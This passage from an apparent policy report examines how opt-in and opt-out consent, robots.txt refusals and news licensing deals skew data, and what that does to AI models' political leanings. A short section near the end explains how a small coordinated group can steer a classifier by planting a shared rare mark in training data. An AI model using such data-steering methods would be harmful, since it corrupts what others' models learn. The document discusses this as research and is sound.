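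Many more people opt in when somebody asks them in person. Across the opt-in studies, 57% of people agreed when researchers wrote to them, 86% when somebody asked them aloud, and 90% when the question was part of admission to a hospital or care home. A hospital that wants to keep opt-in could therefore reduce the bias considerably by asking patients in person instead of in writing.

In the biggest recent example of opt-in by post, Geneva's university hospitals wrote to 44,819 former inpatients. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) report in *REPRESENT* that 23% signed the form, 6% refused, and most of the rest never answered. They then compared the patients who signed with those who didn't answer, leaving out those who refused.

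| Patients | Share who signed |
|---|---|
| French speakers | 29.1% |
| Speakers of other languages with a translated form | 20.9% |
| Speakers of languages with no translated form | 15.4% |
| Swiss nationals | 32.3% |
| Other nationals | 19.9% |
| Men aged 18–40 | 15.6% |
| Men aged 60 and over | 40.0% |
| Patients with cancer | 39.7% |
| Patients with dementia | 19.6% |

Patients whose language had no translated form made up 5.4% of the group but, by the selection formula, about 3.2% of those who signed. Many of these patients may not have objected, since the hospital first sent the form in French.

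In Geneva, people with serious physical illnesses were more likely to sign. In a New Zealand breast cancer register that de Man and colleagues include, the sickest patients were more likely to be missing. Only 10% of women with invasive cancer had not consented, but they included about a third of the women whose cancer had spread (13% of those who had not consented had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had consented). Some of the missing women may never have been asked, because the register didn't distinguish women who refused from women whose clinicians hadn't offered them the form. Māori women were missing about as often as European women (9.8% and 9.9%), and Pacific women more often (14.4%).

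The direction of the bias varies between studies, so a developer can't apply a correction from Geneva in Auckland.

### England's national opt-out

England lets patients opt out of most research and planning that uses their confidential health records. In May 2021 the government announced a central database of GP records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.34 million people opted out in about a month, raising the opt-out rate from 2.77% of patients to 4.97%.

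People in their thirties had the highest opt-out rate, 6.4%, and young children the lowest, 1.4%. The rate was 5.5% for women and 4.4% for men. It varied far more by place, from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, but with no clear link to deprivation. Some of that variation may come from GP practices rather than patients, because earlier research suggested that a few practices had opted patients out by default. The same may be true of a separate opt-out that covers only GP records. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) attributes a tenth of those opt-outs to fewer than ten practices.

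Tazare and colleagues had no data on ethnicity. They cite descriptive figures from before the current scheme, which suggested that Black patients opted out more often than White or Asian patients.

At these rates, the formula gives very small changes. People in their thirties make up 14.8% of patients and 14.6% of the available records. Oldham loses about 7% of its share. The campaign group medConfidential argues that opt-outs have had no material effect on research, and that researchers would have publicised any damage they found. MedConfidential is probably right about common conditions and large groups. But researchers can't easily find such damage, because the opt-out removes the records they would need to detect it.

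The risk is greater for rare conditions. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of ten million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. The effect can be worse when opt-outs aren't random. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer both opt out unusually often, the remaining records can show a link between the two that doesn't exist.

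An opt-out rate also understates how many people object. In May 2026, 27% of British adults thought they had opted out, while England's actual rate was 5.62%, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 people. Another 36% hadn't known they could opt out. An opt-out gives researchers a more representative dataset than an opt-in partly because it treats people who don't know they can refuse as willing.

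### Would a trained model be worse?

No study seems to have compared a medical model trained on all patients' records with one trained only on the records of patients who consented. Tazare and colleagues simulated how leaving out the other patients affects statistics, but not how it affects a model. *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* found that heart patients who consented did not represent all the patients in the clinic's care, but didn't assess whether this changed the relationships between risk factors, which are what a model would learn.

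The damage probably depends on what the missing people have in common. If young men rarely sign, a model that knows each patient's age and sex will be less precise for young men, but its errors needn't lean in any particular direction. The damage is worse when people refuse because of something connected to the outcome. In New Zealand, about 4% of all the women had cancer that had spread, but a model trained on the women who consented would learn a figure of 3%. It would underestimate the risk for everybody, including patients who had consented.

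*Prediction without intervention*, on models that predict missed appointments, similarly argues that people without a stable phone or home leave few digital records, so a model trained on everyone else will misjudge their risk. It also describes a hospital system that tested its model separately on Black and white patients before using it to decide whom to phone with reminders. Missed appointments fell mainly among Black patients. Tests like this can reveal a bias that training introduced, as long as the hospital has enough records from each group.

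### How far this carries over to text

The selection formula also applies to text, but a patient refuses for herself, while a newspaper or hosting company refuses for thousands of writers at once. Cloudflare's default refusal of AI training on millions of domains is like a GP practice opting out all its patients, and a developer can learn little from it about what the writers wanted.

Most contributors to the web stay silent, as most of the Australian mothers did. Training that respects robots.txt is an opt-out system, so its losses should be closer to the 4% in Australia than to the 79%. Requiring permission for every page would be closer to opt-in, and the Geneva results suggest it would lose people who don't read the language of the request and people with less time or money to deal with it. Small sites without a lawyer or a web developer might be the online equivalent, but that is a guess,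 since the health studies measured responses to letters and conversations, not to web standards.

Under the current opt-outs, small languages may make up a larger share of the training text. The Apertus team found that opt-outs removed more English text than text in other languages. Suppose English makes up half of a collection and loses 10%, while the other languages lose 3%. The other languages' share rises from 50% to about 52%, although the model has less text in each of them. The amount lost matters more than the share for a language that already had little text.

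A single organisation may also control most of the material in a small language. If an archive like Te Hiku's holds 80% of a language's recorded speech, its refusal removes that 80% from the training data. Reweighting would then mean repeating the few recordings that remain. English doesn't have this problem, because no publisher holds more than a small part of its material.

News and specialist medicine lose share in the training data because their publishers refuse more often than hobby bloggers do. Developers can correct for this fairly easily by reweighting the data, since software can recognise a page's subject and language. It usually can't identify the author's age, income or ethnicity, so developers can't calculate how often different groups refuse or choose weights for them.

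It's also unclear which share a developer should restore. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, points out that the web doesn't represent the world's languages and cultures in the first place, and that its gaps follow the divide between richer and poorer countries. Weighting a language back to its old share of a web crawl would only restore that imbalance.

### How willingness depends on purpose and beneficiary

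Acceptance rates also depend on what people are agreeing to. In Understanding Patient Data's survey, 45% supported the use of patient data for research, 43% for planning services and 35% for developing AI and digital tools. Support also varied with the NHS's partner, at 47% for research organisations, 42% for drug companies and 35% for technology companies. When asked about their own data, 89% were comfortable with its use, but that includes 49% who said it depended on the situation.

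These answers don't predict people's behaviour very well. Of those who said they had opted out, 42% supported using patient data to develop digital tools, more than the average. Respondents from ethnic minorities were more supportive in several areas and more likely to say they had opted out. Many of those who said they had opted out must be mistaken, but the pattern suggests that some want control over their data without objecting to the research.

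Concern about one company can reduce the data available to everybody. Palantir, an American firm known for its military and intelligence work, supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 60,000 more people opted out over four months in 2026. The minister, James Frith, blamed media interest and told MPs he worried that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data. Among survey respondents who remembered news about the company, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it didn't. The survey can't show whether they objected to Palantir because it is foreign, because it is a company, or because of its other work.

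The increase is only about 0.1% of the population. But the national opt-out is a single setting, so a patient who uses it to keep her records from one company also withdraws them from most university research. A developer restriction would have let her refuse only that company.

In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) tested what people do when they have finer choices about how their data is used. They built a chatbot on Apertus that answered questions about upcoming Swiss ballots, then asked 205 users to donate their anonymised conversations for training an open model. Some users could only accept or decline. Others got a dashboard for limiting how researchers could use their data and for how long. Separately, some users saw a label summarising where the data would go and what protected it.

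Overall, 91.7% donated, and neither the dashboard nor the label made a significant difference. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) had also found that a more transparent AI system didn't make 240 people more willing to share data, although people who trusted AI in general were more willing. But in the Swiss experiment, 67.6% of those with the dashboard limited their data to academic use. Without the dashboard, a developer might have taken the high donation rate as permission for commercial training too.

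### Can restrictions bring in more data?

A restriction reduces the data a developer can use, but it may also persuade people to contribute data they would otherwise withhold, or to record something nobody would otherwise have recorded. Tarkowski makes this case for data that its holders can't release openly, and proposes trusts, cooperatives and other forms of shared governance to make more of it available. New Zealand's official guidance for businesses, data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI*, similarly advises them to find out what data Māori would share, on what conditions and for what purposes, and to work with Māori to collect important data that is missing.

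The argument is strongest for small languages, where a few hours of new speech can matter more than millions of extra English pages. Te Hiku's archive and the hundreds of datasets on Mozilla Data Collective show that communities share data when they can set terms, but not how much they would have shared under an open licence.

Wildemann and Ambach's experiment compared people with and without control over their data, and found that offering control through a dashboard did not increase donations. But an increase would have been hard to detect, because 91.7% of participants donated and only about 17 people declined. The participants had also chosen to join a study about a non-commercial Swiss model, in a country where trust in institutions is high. A community that has already seen outsiders profit from its recordings might respond differently. There is some evidence that other terms can help.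 *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reports that effect at low prices, but it asked users of X about a scenario, so it may not predict what they would really sell.

England offers a rough comparison on a much larger scale. medConfidential says that almost nobody opted out when the NHS began its pandemic-only collection of GP records in 2020, and that the number of national opt-outs fell slightly. A year later, more than a million people opted out over the plan for a general database. The narrower purpose may have kept those people's records available in 2020. But the pandemic was an emergency, and campaigners publicised an opt-out deadline in 2021, so purpose alone can't explain the whole difference. People could also find a similar promise less convincing in future because the pandemic records were later used to train Foresight.

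Even if restrictions bring in more data, some developers may end up with less. In a hypothetical community of 100 speakers, 30 record something if the only choice is an open licence, and anyone can use those recordings. If speakers can choose the purpose, 80 take part, but two thirds of them allow only academic research, as in the Swiss experiment. Researchers would then have recordings from 80 speakers instead of 30, while companies would have recordings from about 27.

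A speech project could test this directly by offering an open licence to some randomly chosen speakers and a choice of purposes to the others. It would then compare how many hours each group recorded and who declined to take part.

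## Do restrictions change a model's political leanings and values?

If careful, moderate news sites refuse AI crawlers while partisan ones allow them, models might drift towards the partisan sites' views. This would require three things, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before. Refusal has to vary with a site's politics or reliability, that difference has to show up in the text developers train on, and models have to pick up the leanings of that text.

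### Which news sites refuse?

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Both lists came from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff rate outlets by hand for political bias and factual accuracy. The researchers checked each site's robots.txt file for rules about 63 AI crawlers.

Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In copies saved by the Internet Archive, the reputable share rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the misinformation share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Of 14 misinformation sites that ranked among the 10,000 most popular sites on the web, ten fully barred no AI crawler, so obscurity doesn't fully explain why misinformation sites rarely bar AI crawlers.

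However, a site can also block a crawler at the server. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to that crawler than their robots.txt files indicate. Some of their owners may simply use a security service that blocks it.

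Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, grouped 3,668 news outlets by politics as well as reliability, again using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and checked which ones barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. They also used a political scale that doesn't depend on those ratings and covers about 15,200 sites of all kinds. Other researchers had built it by linking half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and scoring each website by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links.

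| Sites | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|
| **News outlets, by Media Bias/Fact Check rating** | |
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| **All kinds of sites, by who shares their links** | |
| Balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Strongly Democratic audience | 7.3% |
| Strongly Republican audience | 7.0% |

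On both scales, sites in the political middle block crawlers most often. This difference is recent. In September 2022, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan sites blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, the public web archive.

The difference between left and right is less certain, because it appears only in the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets may differ even if other websites don't. But the service's staff judge both politics and accuracy, and if they apply the right-leaning label mainly to small or unreliable outlets, the 4.1% figure could reflect size or reliability more than politics.

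The likely effect on a dataset depends heavily on which scale is used to classify outlets' politics. Suppose a collection starts with equal amounts of text from neutral and right-leaning news outlets, and that outlets publish the same amount whether or not they refuse. At the Media Bias/Fact Check rates, 42.0% of the neutral text and 95.9% of the right-leaning text remains, so by the selection formula in the last section, the collection becomes about 30% neutral and 70% right-leaning. At the rates for outlets with balanced and strongly Republican audiences, the split is only 47 to 53.

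### Has the training data shifted?

The web collection FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites' refusals should affect what it contains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its first release from 2020 with one from 2025. Text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the tokens. Strongly right-leaning text rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and strongly left-leaning text from 18.9% to 22.4%. They don't say what those partisan figures are percentages of, but the base is presumably text from rated outlets rather than the whole web. On the audience scale, the partisan share rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases, which don't match these results.

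Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused the shift. They compared only two releases, and the shift could also have happened because Common Crawl changed which sites it visited or because partisan sites published more. They also found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

A study of state media comes closer to showing a cause. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) picked out the FineWeb pages from outlets that governments own, fund or manage. They divided the outlets into editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and government-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. The government-controlled outlets' share of these English pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

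Most of that rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to independent outlets opting out. The collection had roughly 67 independent pages for every 100 controlled ones before this second jump, and about eight per 100 by the last crawl.

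The 93% figure depends partly on how the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, is classified. The database that Li and colleagues used moved the agency from independent to controlled in 2025, and they applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so even a large change in their mix affects a tiny part of the collection. State media matter more in languages with little text online. In the multilingual version of FineWeb, they supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, more than half of them from controlled outlets. They supply 6.8% of Māori pages, all from independent outlets. If those outlets refused access, the collection would lose a noticeable part of its Māori text.

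### Do models take on the leanings of their data?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the politics of three open models with the politics of their training data. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning. For every right-leaning document, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two post-training datasets.

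The main pretraining data of OLMo 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If sites refused at the Media Bias/Fact Check rates, a collection that started with that ratio would end up with about 1.48. Refusals would then bring the numbers of left- and right-leaning documents closer together, but they would also remove a lot of reliable reporting.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' politics using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one on free childcare. They put each statement to the models in many wordings, collected 2,160 answers, and combined the results into positions on eight issues, including migration and welfare. They also measured how far the training documents supported or opposed the same positions. The average correlation between a model's positions and those of its data was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

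The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. The pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The result therefore can't show how sensitive a model is to the differences that refusals create.

**Experiments with state media.** In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and made three versions by continuing its pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained news articles scripted by the Chinese government, the second contained other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of the Chinese web. Each version then received ordinary post-training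 in English.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When Waight and colleagues asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra text from the general web answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

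So the choice of sources can change a model's political answers, and the change can persist through post-training. But this experiment gave a model concentrated, one-sided text late in training. Refusals keep a small amount of varied text out of training from the start, which may have much less effect.

State-coordinated text can make up a large share of the data on particular subjects. In CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated articles. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copies.

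Commercial models show a similar pattern. About 75% of the time, human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable to the Chinese government when the question was asked in Chinese rather than English. Across 37 other countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from that of everything else written in a language. Messing, who co-wrote the study, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the study.

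Sources also affect a model's answers when it retrieves them instead of training on them. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belonged to, and gave them articles from different countries' state media. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they retrieved, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Retrieving from Wikipedia usually made the English answers more accurate, judged against Wikipedia, while retrieving from state media lowered accuracy in half of the 16 comparisons. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but the results are still a reason to study the blocking of retrieval crawlers as well as training crawlers, although news outlets block retrieval crawlers less often.

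Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that models' leanings towards particular countries come from post-training. They compared seven models from American, French and Chinese developers before and after post-training. The models read short accounts of conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles to make sure a preference wasn't just a response to the story.

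Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six had moved in the direction you would expect from their developer's home region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its pretrained version, which had learned mainly from Chinese text, had no significant preference for or against China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to one. The exception was Yi, another Chinese model, which moved slightly against China.

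Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model may have leanings that this test doesn't bring out. Ceron and colleagues found that before post-training, OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its data, though its answers were less consistent. Post-training mostly strengthened these positions. The two studies asked about different things, and a model could learn clear associations about welfare policy from the web without learning a preference between two countries in an invented border dispute.

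Given these results, a developer's post-training can probably outweigh a shift of a few percentage points in the pretraining data, at least on the subjects and in the languages that the post-training covers. The pretraining sources matter more elsewhere. In the Chinese experiment, for example, the post-training was in English, and the scripted articles had their strongest effect in Chinese.

A direct test would train one model with the sites that opted out and another without them, then compare their political leanings. None of these experiments did this. The matched pair of models from the experiment on the data compliance gap would be a natural starting point, since their developers tested them for knowledge and reasoning but not political leaning. Norway's Mímir project also varied restricted text, and scored its models for fairness and truthfulness but not political leaning.

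A direct test would have to ask each question in many ways. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where their neutral passages fell between arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was between requests with the same topic, language and model, and came from how the researchers worded them. A researcher who used only one wording could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the missing sites. The models in a direct test would also need to be large enough, and have enough post-training, to answer political questions consistently.

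### Does copyright favour prejudiced text?

In 2018, before many sites had rules for AI crawlers, the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued that copyright was already pushing developers towards biased data. A developer who fears a lawsuit will choose text that is out of copyright or easy to get with little legal risk. One of her examples was the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after a fraud. The emails, which a regulator had published, were convenient for research but came from a narrow group of people. Levendowski proposed treating training as fair use so that developers could choose better sources.

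*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained only on text written before 1918, supports part of her argument. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of the models continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock antisemitic figure of the period. This example shows that the model had learned the prejudice, but it doesn't show how often the model would express it unprompted, because the prompt named the subject.

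English collections have similar problems. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) notes that early twentieth-century writers often made racial generalisations when describing places outside Europe. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that its model may produce offensive text. Nearly 98% of that model's training data came from Harvard Library's book collections, so it learned almost entirely from books the library had chosen to keep.

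Post-training might not remove such prejudices. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that post-training only modestly changed the strength of stereotypes in three small models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites studies in which it reduced the bias models expressed openly but left subtler forms in place.

The argument about old books is weaker for today's open collections, such as the Common Pile, which has plenty of modern writing alongside its old books. The point about convenience still applies, and state media are now a good example. Waight and colleagues suggest that state-owned outlets often have no paywall because they don't face the financial pressure that independent newspapers do. Those newspapers have more reason to charge readers, block crawlers and sue developers.

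### Correcting the balance

Developers can correct some of the shift by reweighting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest measuring which kinds of site refuse and adjusting how often training draws on the rest. In the example where neutral and right-leaning text went from an equal split to 30 to 70, each remaining neutral document would have to count about 2.3 times as much as each right-leaning one. This takes little extra compute, since news is a small part of the web. But, as with patients' notes, reweighting can't replace the text the refusing sites would have contributed.

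Licensing can bring back the missing articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other AI crawlers, which they attribute to licensing deals. Such a deal improves one company's data but not public collections such as FineWeb.

A developer can also remove one-sided text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian web pages by topic, because Russian law punishes people who depart from the state's position on subjects such as gay rights. Pages on those subjects therefore don't show what Russian speakers would write if they were free to disagree. The filter removes some propaganda, but it can't add the opinions that people were afraid to publish.

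Post-training takes little time and compute, but it can move a problem from one group to another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to answer survey questions as people of different ages, sexes, countries and levels of education, and compared the answers with those of real respondents to the World Values Survey. For the Polish model Bielik, further training on the five groups it represented worst took under 15 minutes and reduced the mismatch by 16.8%. After the training, older Chinese people replaced older Americans among the groups it represented worst.

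All these methods need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. Restoring the web's earlier mix would also restore its earlier leanings. Equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text would look fair to many Americans, but the categories fit other countries less well, and they don't distinguish careful reporting from made-up stories. Ceron and colleagues reject equal room for every opinion as a goal, because it could include defences of Nazism. A target based on reliability seems easier to justify, but a developer who relied on Media Bias/Fact Check would let one private organisation decide which outlets count as reliable.

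In practice, the developer usually chooses a model's political leanings, within limits that governments set. China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what is in their training data, so that others can trace a model's leanings and debate them.

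A public broadcaster that refuses all AI training keeps control of its work, but its refusal also gives RT and other government-controlled outlets a larger share of the state-media text that models learn from.

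## What happens when data is open to some developers and closed to others?

Many news publishers admit some developers and refuse others. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but barred other AI crawlers. These six papers have four owners, all of which have signed deals with OpenAI, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). This is a developer restriction, but developers seem to get past it by paying rather than through good conduct.

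### Who has signed with whom?

By late 2026 many large publishers had sold to more than one developer.

| Publisher | Developers | What is public about the terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | About $250 million over five years from OpenAI; up to $50 million a year for three years from Meta |
| Associated Press (AP) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Its archive for OpenAI, a live feed for Google, election-night polling data for Anthropic |
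| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon, Meta | The Meta deal runs for several years |
| People Inc. | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta | Meta pays a flat fee for unlimited access |
| *New York Times* | Google, Amazon | $100 million from Google |

Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public only because its departing chief executive mentioned it at a staff meeting, Davies (2026) reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, whose journalism would reach users through Siri, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

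So the deals are more often selective than exclusive. The *New York Times* sells to Amazon while suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and Condé Nast has joined a lawsuit against the Canadian developer Cohere. There are also few buyers. Of the 73 deals Jia and colleagues collected, OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity in three.

The people who wrote the text rarely choose which developers can use it. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024, and Jia and colleagues report that none of it went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Reddit also decides which developers to refuse, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly crawling its site against its wishes. Anthropic disputes the claim.

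What developers buy is changing too. Rob Kelly, who tracks 99 AI licensing deals, says the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. He now counts training as the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50%, with retrieval catching up, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A deal can include training without emphasizing it, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

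### Do models come to know different things?

Models without access to publishers' latest material probably do worse on questions about very recent events. Anthropic long held that fair use covered its use of publishers' content, and it signed no news deals while its rivals did. Without publishers' latest material, Claude was badly limited on time-sensitive questions, according to *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the trade magazine Adweek. Anthropic then signed with the AP. On the night of the US midterm elections, Claude gave up-to-the-minute polling data and credited the agency, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

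Licensing deals affect what a model can look up. It's much less clear that they change what it learns in training, since Fan and colleagues found that removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data barely changed test scores. A model whose developer has no licence for the *Wall Street Journal* can still learn about the paper's scoops from other sources that repeat them. It would miss details that nobody repeated, but no study seems to have compared models trained with and without a particular licence.

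Differences between countries are more plausible. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. If so, ChatGPT may draw on a single newspaper's account of a small country's politics while a rival's chatbot draws on several. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

### Who gains when sites close?

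Developers who crawled the web early have text that a newcomer can no longer collect with permission. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from popular sites in FineWeb-Edu and found that more than 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 came from domains that had barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025.

However, FineWeb-Edu is public, so a newcomer can download the old pages too. A newcomer is at a disadvantage only if it honours refusals made after the crawl, as the public project Apertus does. Old copies don't include anything published since a site closed, so any developer who wants that material has to get a licence or ignore the refusal.

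Licences favour rich developers because many charge a flat fee. Fifty million dollars a year is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but it is more than a university could spend on one publisher. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper by a European policy group, argues that licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rights holders and leaves out smaller ones on both sides. The list of buyers fits that description, but it doesn't show that any newcomer built a worse model for lack of a licence. The small losses in Fan and colleagues' experiment suggest that a lack of general training text isn't yet newcomers' main obstacle.

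Small companies can offer a share of future income instead of a fee. ProRata, which makes an AI search box for publishers' websites, has signed up almost 1,500 publications by promising them half of the advertising revenue. As far as Kelly knows, it hadn't paid them by September 2026.

### Data strikes

Selective access gives contributors bargaining power if developers would be worse off without the data they withhold. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, tested this on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Using two sets of film ratings, from about 6,000 and 138,000 users, they deleted the ratings of randomly chosen "strikers", retrained the system, and measured how often it still recommended films that users had rated highly.

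With everyone's data, the smaller system caught 77.4% of those films. An identical list for everyone would have caught about 76.0%, so personalisation added 1.4 points. A strike by 30% of users cut the score to 76.7%, halving that benefit. With 37.5% of users on strike, the system did no better than a method from 1999. Even a benefit of 1.4 points can matter commercially. The paper cites an estimate that personalisation was worth $1 billion to Netflix.

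The larger system was harder to hurt.

| Share of personalisation lost when 30% strike | 6,000 users | 138,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| All users, including strikers | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike to harm the other users as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller one. The extra ratings repeated the same patterns of taste many times. Most of the remaining damage fell on the strikers, who got generic recommendations because the system no longer had data on what they liked.

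Language models have no real equivalent of that second effect. A novelist who withholds her books gets the same answers from a chatbot as anyone else. So only the 4.2% figure applies to language models, and their training text is far larger than a set of film ratings.

Groups with unusual tastes had more power. When half the horror fans went on strike, the score for the remaining horror fans fell by 0.24%, compared with 0.03% for everyone else. Vincent and colleagues suggest that groups defined by language might be an even clearer case. If the main archive of a small language refused a developer access, the model could become noticeably worse in that language, but the people who noticed would be the language's own speakers, which may give them a reason not to strike.

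### Changing the data instead of withholding it

A much smaller group can affect a model if its members coordinate what they contribute. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic set out the theory in 2023, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) summarises it as coordinated behaviour by users to steer a model towards a shared goal. Suppose freelancers want a job site's software to classify their CVs under a certain skill. They all add the same rare mark to their CVs and list that skill. In the simplest case, the software gives any CV with the mark whichever label is most common among marked CVs in its training data. The group then succeeds if

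α > (1 − α) × ξ

where α is the group's share of the training data and ξ is the share of other people's CVs that already carry the mark. If one in 1,000 of the others has it, a group that supplies just over 0.1% of the data is enough.

This needs far fewer people than a strike because the group is teaching the model one association, for which there is almost no competing data, rather than trying to make the model worse in general. That could help people who want a particular outcome, but it wouldn't stop a developer from using their work. Other groups may also be trying to teach the model something else. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to that case and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims match.

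### Would a strike work on a language model?

Nobody seems to have simulated a data strike on a large language model, so the evidence is indirect. Developers can replace withheld text with other people's writing on the same subject or with text written by models. Both substitutes weaken a strike by people whose work resembles what is already available. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even publishers may have little bargaining power if the industry can do without licences. Better ways of measuring what each contributor's data is worth wouldn't fix that, because developers who don't need the data can refuse to pay even a fair price for it.

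Denmark's news industry has come closest to a national strike. Almost all of it, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through an organisation called DPCMO, so OpenAI can't sign one large newspaper and ignore the others. But no Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute examined the case. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google didn't dispute having trained on its members' work but wouldn't pay for it. In February 2026 DPCMO announced that it was suing OpenAI. Models had already learned from its members' articles, so DPCMO could threaten to withhold only future ones.

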